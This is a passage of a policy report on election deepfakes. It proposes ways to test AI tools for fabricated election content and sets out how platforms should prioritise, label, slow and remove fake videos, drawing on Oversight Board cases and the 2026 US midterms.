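For each of the first five claims, the developer makes 300 harmful requests in each medium, 50 for every combination of language and version. The pass mark is no failures in 300. A tool that passes could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1%, because a tool that fails once in 100 requests has a 5% chance of no failures in 300. The other four claims get 60 requests per medium, with a pass mark of no more than three failures. The total is 6,960 harmful requests, or 1,740 for a company whose models produce only text.

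A failure is any finished result that makes the false claim in a form people could take as genuine, at any point in the conversation. Leaving out one incriminating detail shouldn't count as a pass, since another tool may add it. A tool that fails on average once in 1,000 requests has about a one in four chance of at least one failure in a set of 300, so a single failure should lead to a fix and a fresh set of requests, but needn't halt a release by itself.

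Each harmful request should be paired with a similar legitimate one, such as a real candidate's withdrawal statement, a correct polling notice, a poster warning voters about fake robocalls, or an obvious cartoon of a politician. The legitimate requests should also include policy arguments. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the tool refuses or alters so much that the result no longer serves its purpose. A limit of 2%, or six in 300, would be a reasonable start.

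The developer should report the two rates separately, because a tool that refuses everything and one that allows everything both score 50% on a combined measure but need opposite fixes. Each request should also have a version for each major party, because a filter that blocks jokes about one side more often than the other would be unfair and invite the accusations of bias that AI companies already face.

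Meta AI's fake executive order shows that safeguards can weaken between April and October of the same year. Developers should repeat the test after every model update and again shortly before voting starts, using some requests they have kept out of training.

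## What platforms should guard first

Platforms have to deal with the fabrications that AI developers didn't stop and those that people made by other means. They can see how fast a post is spreading and ask the person it depicts whether it is genuine. But they get far more reports than their staff can read, so the order in which human reviewers see reports matters as much as the rules they apply.

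### Reports that nobody read

In October 2024, less than two weeks before elections in Iraqi Kurdistan, a media outlet tied to one of the two main parties posted a recording in which two politicians from the other party seemed to plan to rig the vote. Two people reported the post, and Meta closed both reports without human review, according to *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, a decision by the Oversight Board, the panel of outside experts that Meta set up to review its content decisions. Meta's system for spotting posts that may go viral also flagged it, but Meta dropped it because its "virality was not high enough". The post had about 200,000 views, and three others with the same recording had over 1.5 million between them.

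The Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026) describes a milder case from November 2025. An eight-second video showed Péter Magyar, then Hungary's main opposition leader, ranting about campaign robocalls. In 20 days, 209 people reported it. Meta sent one of those reports for review, and software made the decision. The video looks like a joke, and Magyar won the election in April, so it probably did little harm. Meta's reasoning is more worrying. The company told the board that the video wouldn't have merited an AI label, partly because it appeared "well in advance of a critical event". The board never ruled on the case because the user deleted the post.

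In the same month, a Facebook user posted a deepfake of a Labour councillor in Scotland making an inflammatory remark about refugees. The councillor reported it herself, but no human reviewed it, even after an appeal, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026). The album containing it had about 5,000 views. That is a small number for Facebook, but it could be a large share of the people who vote for one councillor, if most of the viewers lived nearby.

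### Putting reports in order

A platform should therefore count views by people who can vote in the race and compare that count with the size of the race. In the local primary used for the ranking, a fake withdrawal moved 200 votes when 5,000 voters saw it. At that rate, one seen by 1,000 voters would move 40 votes, which is 16% of the primary's 250-vote margin but 0.04% of the 100,000-vote margin in the national example.

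The table turns the primary's estimates into a queue. The times are proposals, and they count from the first report.

| Claim | Votes moved per 1,000 viewers | Human review, normally | Human review, last three days | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's withdrawal | 40 | 4 hours | 30 minutes | Ask the candidate |
| Wrong date, cancelled vote or wrong polling place | 6–13 | 4 hours | 30 minutes | Check official information |
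| Fake fraud, or danger at a polling place | No estimate | 4 hours | 30 minutes | Ask the election office |
| Endorsement or defection | 16–18 | 24 hours | 1 hour | Slow sharing and ask the endorser |
| Scandal or extreme statement | 11 | 24 hours | 2 hours | Slow sharing and look for the source |
| Leader's changed position | 1 | 48 hours | 24 hours, or 1 hour before a ballot measure | Ask the leader |
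| Ordinary policy argument | 8 | None | None | Leave it to fact-checkers and users |

Audience size can change the order within a row or between rows. A fabricated scandal about to reach 4,000 local voters should come before a false withdrawal claim that will reach 1,000. False polling places come near the top despite their low score because a reviewer can check one in a minute and the people it misleads may lose their vote. Policy arguments get no special review because no single fact would settle most of them, and blocking them would restrict ordinary debate.

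The limit should be as short as half an hour because the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours and the Macri video appeared the night before the vote. Where people can vote early, the shorter deadlines for claims about withdrawals and for voting notices should apply from the first day of voting.

If 2,000 reports a day qualified for fast review in the last three days and each took ten minutes, a platform would need about 42 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. The number of reports is a guess, but even at ten times that number the cost would be small for a company of Meta's size. Finding reviewers who know the language and the local politics would be harder. Meta had no Kurdish-language fact-checkers during the 2024 election.

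### Denials and official information

The best defence against a fake withdrawal, endorsement or defection is a denial by the person it depicts, and platforms should show that denial to the people who saw the fake. Mauricio Macri denied the Buenos Aires video on his own account within hours, but his followers weren't necessarily the people who had watched it. Platforms can reach those viewers because they know which accounts a post reached.

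Nobody seems to have tested this in an experiment. The nearest evidence is that Dan's fact-checks reduced the damage from fake scandals and sometimes removed it. This defence takes little effort, but platforms should use it only for public statements. Someone caught in a genuine private recording may also deny it, and a platform that spread the denial would be spreading a lie.

Showing official voting information beside a false notice is also cheap, and a platform can prepare the information months ahead. The best evidence is indirect. Gerber and colleagues' letters about ballot secrecy brought more first-time voters to the polls, which suggests that accurate official information can correct a false worry. But a panel beside every post about voting gives readers no reason to think that a particular post is wrong. It is better to remove a notice with a false date and send the correct date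 to everyone who saw it.

### Slowing an unverified recording

A platform can stop recommending a suspicious recording, or ask people to confirm before they share it, while someone checks whether it is real. TikTok reported in 2021 that the rate of sharing fell by 24% when it put a banner on videos its fact-checkers couldn't verify and asked people whether they really wanted to share them. Those videos weren't specifically about elections.

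Meta has a version of this for posts that carry one of its "High Risk" labels. People who try to reshare one may see a notice that the content may be digitally created or altered. At the time of the Kurdish ruling, the notice didn't appear on Facebook reels or Instagram stories, and a label alone didn't stop Meta from recommending a post.

Slowing the spread of suspected fakes can also delay true recordings. A whistleblower's genuine tape of a candidate taking a bribe looks like a fake at first, and if it comes out on the last weekend before the vote, a day's delay may be as bad as a ban. Any slowdown should therefore expire after a few hours unless a named member of staff renews it.

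### What labels do

Meta uses three labels. "AI Info" goes on images whose metadata shows that AI made them, and on content whose uploader discloses AI use. The two "High Risk" labels go on realistic media that are unusually likely to mislead the public about something important. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organisations, argues that this threshold is too high and that Meta should label anything with a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public.

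Platforms also miss much of the content that their simpler labels should cover. In autumn 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, put 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. When Indicator repeated the test in early 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. These were easy cases, because the files came from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and Indicator wasn't trying to hide anything.

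It isn't clear how much effect a label has when it appears. A note about AI made no measurable difference to support for Cape independence. But FiftyPlusOne describes a study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants that added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. In it, voters trusted the labelled videos less and were less receptive to their message. The disclaimers had more effect when people noticed them, which may explain why the two results differ.

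The same study shows the danger of labelling by mistake, since some of its videos were real. Hameleers and Marquart tested this directly by showing 788 Dutch adults a genuine video in which Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, talked about climate policy. Some participants then read a made-up fact-check that called either the video a deepfake or its claims inaccurate. Both versions reduced the video's credibility by about the same amount, although participants found the deepfake accusation harder to believe. In a pilot test, the deepfake accusation cut the video's credibility from 4.37 to 3.78 on a seven-point scale.

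The false fact-checks didn't change people's views of the climate policy. That is reassuring for speeches about policy but less so for endorsements, which persuade only people who think they happened. The damage was also greatest among people who thought climate change was urgent, who were the most inclined to agree with Timmermans. Falsely labeling a real defection as fake might therefore be most effective on the defector's own admirers.

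A platform shouldn't put "may be AI" on every clip its software flags. When an endorsement looks fake, the platform should ask the supposed endorser and, if they deny it, say so in the label.

### Finding and removing impersonations

YouTube has the most developed tool for finding fakes of a particular person. A politician who enrols provides a photo ID and a short selfie video, from which YouTube makes a mathematical template of the face (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). It then compares each new upload with the template and shows the politician any matches. Since August 2026, politicians have also been able to file a claim that blocks a video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim, for example by arguing that the video is parody, in the public interest or unaltered, but labelling it as made with AI is not a defence.

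Parties and election offices should get candidates to enrol in YouTube's likeness detection when they register to run. Verification can take up to five days and the tool doesn't scan older videos, so a candidate who enrols after finding a fake on the last weekend of the campaign will be too late. YouTube opened the tool to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists in March but didn't disclose how many people were in it or which countries they came from. It added voice matching in September, according to Macdonald (2026), *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*.

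TikTok announced a similar tool for politicians on 20 November, more than two weeks after the US midterms (Euronews' *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures* (2026)). Its written rules fit the ranking unusually well. In 2023 it had already barred the use of AI-made likenesses of public figures for political endorsements.

Politicians could also use these tools to hide something real. A senator embarrassed by genuine footage could claim that it is a deepfake, and a blocking claim would help him more than a false denial. Platforms would make such false claims riskier for politicians by having a person check every blocking claim about a politician and by requiring a sworn statement for claims made in the last weeks before a vote.

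Removal also restricts speech more than the other defences do. After a case in March 2026, the Oversight Board stressed that being misleading isn't by itself a reason to restrict AI-made content, according to NDTV. In the Scottish case, it ordered Meta to take the video down because a majority thought it was hate speech against refugees. Most members thought faking the councillor's views would have justified only a "High Risk AI" label. A label is reasonable for an ordinary fake statement but too weak for a fake withdrawal on the eve of a vote, because a supporter who scrolls past it may not vote for the candidate.

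### Notes, advertising and the 2026 midterms

The midterms were the first nationwide US vote since Meta replaced its paid American fact-checkers with Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers 6,519 notes that Meta displayed between 4 October and 3 November. About a quarter (1,669, or roughly 54 a day across Facebook, Instagram and Threads) were about US politics. Many added opinions or unneeded context instead of checking a fact.

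The notes did have the advantage that they could appear on politicians' own posts, which Meta used to forbid its fact-checkers from flagging. But 54 political notes a day is very few for a national election, and a note appears only after enough other users rate it helpful. Notes are therefore a poor defence against a fake that has two days to spread. X also relies on user notes and labels some AI content, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

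Meta's rules on advertising were stricter. It blocked new political ads from 27 October through election day, as it has before each US election since 2020. It does this because there is too little time left to contest new claims (Greenwood (2026), in *Meta Is Freezing Political Ads Before Election Day*). An ad that had already appeared at least once could keep running, but the advertiser couldn't change its text or add a disclaimer.

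Meta's freeze on new political ads stops people from paying to spread a new fake in the last week before an election. It doesn't affect unpaid posts, and it stops the victim of a fake from buying an ad to deny it. Meta could fix the second problem by letting a candidate or election office run a verified denial during the freeze, limited to the false claim and the correction.

The Oversight Board's September rulings came too late to change much before the vote. The board called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and made nine recommendations, giving Meta 60 days, until 16 November, to respond (Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The board also wanted Meta to prioritize reported AI content, according to Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally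 inadequate'*. That would have helped the Scottish councillor, but a rule for all AI content would put a fake withdrawal in the same queue as millions of harmless pictures.

### What the law adds

No US federal law regulates deepfakes in campaigns. At least 29 states had laws on AI in campaign ads by June 2026. By October about 31 states did, and at least 28 of them required disclosure, according to Walker (2026) in *The AI deepfake election is starting to get litigious*.

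Many of these laws apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election or only to media meant to harm a candidate. Reuters reports that many cover campaigns but not ordinary social media users. A law with all these limits wouldn't cover an anonymous account that posts a fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn.

Courts have also struck down some laws, including two that a federal judge in California rejected in August 2025. One would have required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes, and he found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. The other restricted deceptive election media directly, and he found that it violated the First Amendment.

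Candidates have turned to lawyers anyway. In August, Congressman Derrick Van Orden posted an AI-made video in which Rebecca Cooke, his Democratic opponent in Wisconsin, seemed to promise free healthcare to every "illegal alien". Her attorneys sent him a cease-and-desist letter on 30 September, and he replied with an AI video of a duck shouting "cease and desist". In Texas, Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint against Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick over AI attack ads, which his campaign later removed. Texas bans such ads in the 30 days before an election if they are meant to influence it, but Goodwin thinks the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting.

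The EU puts more of the duty on platforms. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to assess and reduce risks to elections or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Its AI Act requires deepfakes to be disclosed but exempts private individuals acting in a personal capacity, so it doesn't cover many hoaxers. Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU in October 2025 because of new rules on political advertising.

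Laws can punish someone afterwards and give platforms a reason to prepare, but they don't work in two days. On the last weekend before the vote, the platform's own staff will decide what voters see.

### A fabricated defection, hour by hour

Suppose a local primary is on Tuesday and a popular sheriff has endorsed candidate A. At 9:00 on Sunday morning, an account posts a fake video in which the sheriff appears to drop A and back B. Nobody at the platform knows yet that the video is fake.

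| Time on Sunday | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 9:40 | Users report the video. It shows an endorsement in a race with a vote in two days, so it joins the one-hour queue whatever its view count. | Software |
| 10:15 | A reviewer finds no trace of the announcement on the sheriff's accounts or in local news. The reviewer stops recommendations and adds a notice for anyone trying to share it, for six hours at most. | Reviewer |
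| 10:20 | Staff phone the sheriff on a number he registered before the campaign, and ask him to answer on his own account. | Elections team |
| 12:30 | The sheriff posts a video saying he still backs A. | The sheriff |
| 12:45 | The platform removes the fake and its copies, leaves up posts that debunk it, and shows the sheriff's denial to everyone who saw it. | Two senior staff from the elections team |
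| 13:30 | The team sends other platforms a digital fingerprint of the file, so that they can find copies. | Elections team |
| 18:00 | The uploader appeals. | Someone who had no part in the removal |

The reviewer shouldn't rely on detection software or chatbots. The best detector in Shykula and colleagues' tests was far from perfect, and Ahmed found that most chatbots can't recognise AI-made media. Copies should be easier to find. Meta says it now considers storing content that gets a high-risk label so that it can label identical copies, except those posted to condemn or debunk it.

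Candidate A's campaign will probably call the video fake within minutes, but its denial shouldn't count as evidence, because it would have the same motive to deny a real defection by the sheriff. Candidate B's campaign has a motive to call the video real.

If the sheriff confirms the defection, the reviewer should lift the limits at once and tell the people who saw the sharing notice that the video is real. If he hasn't answered by 16:15, the limits expire, and the platform adds a line saying he has neither confirmed nor denied the defection. If the video had been a supposed secret recording instead of an announcement, his denial alone wouldn't justify removal, and the platform should post his denial beside the recording and keep looking for evidence.

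Platforms can suppress genuine material by mistake. In October 2020, three weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story based on files from Hunter Biden's laptop, then changed its policy within days. The files turned out to be largely genuine, and Twitter's chief executive later called the decision a mistake. Republicans still cite the block as proof that platforms favour Democrats.

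The platform can use the ranking's numbers to decide how sure it should be before it acts. If it did nothing, 5,000 voters would see the fake by Tuesday, and it would move 78 votes. If it removed the fake after 1,000 voters had seen it, the fake would move about 16 votes, or about 62 fewer.

Now suppose the defection is real and the platform removes the video anyway. Another 4,000 voters would have seen it. If 80% of them had believed it, 16% of the believers had changed their vote and half of those changes had lasted until Tuesday, the video would have moved 256 votes. Those voters lose true information they would have acted on. If a vote changed by a fake video is as bad as a vote left unchanged because a real one was removed, the platform should remove the video only if it is at least 80% sure it is fake.

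A pause does much less harm. If pausing a real video loses a tenth of its remaining audience, or about 26 votes, the platform should pause the video once it is about 30% sure. Between those two levels of confidence, it should slow the video's spread and keep trying to reach the sheriff.

A real defector can also go on television, so a mistaken removal does less harm. If half of the 4,000 voters heard the news somewhere else, the threshold for removal would fall to about 67%. The threshold would be higher in a race that no broadcaster covers, where a platform may be the only place the sheriff can make his case.
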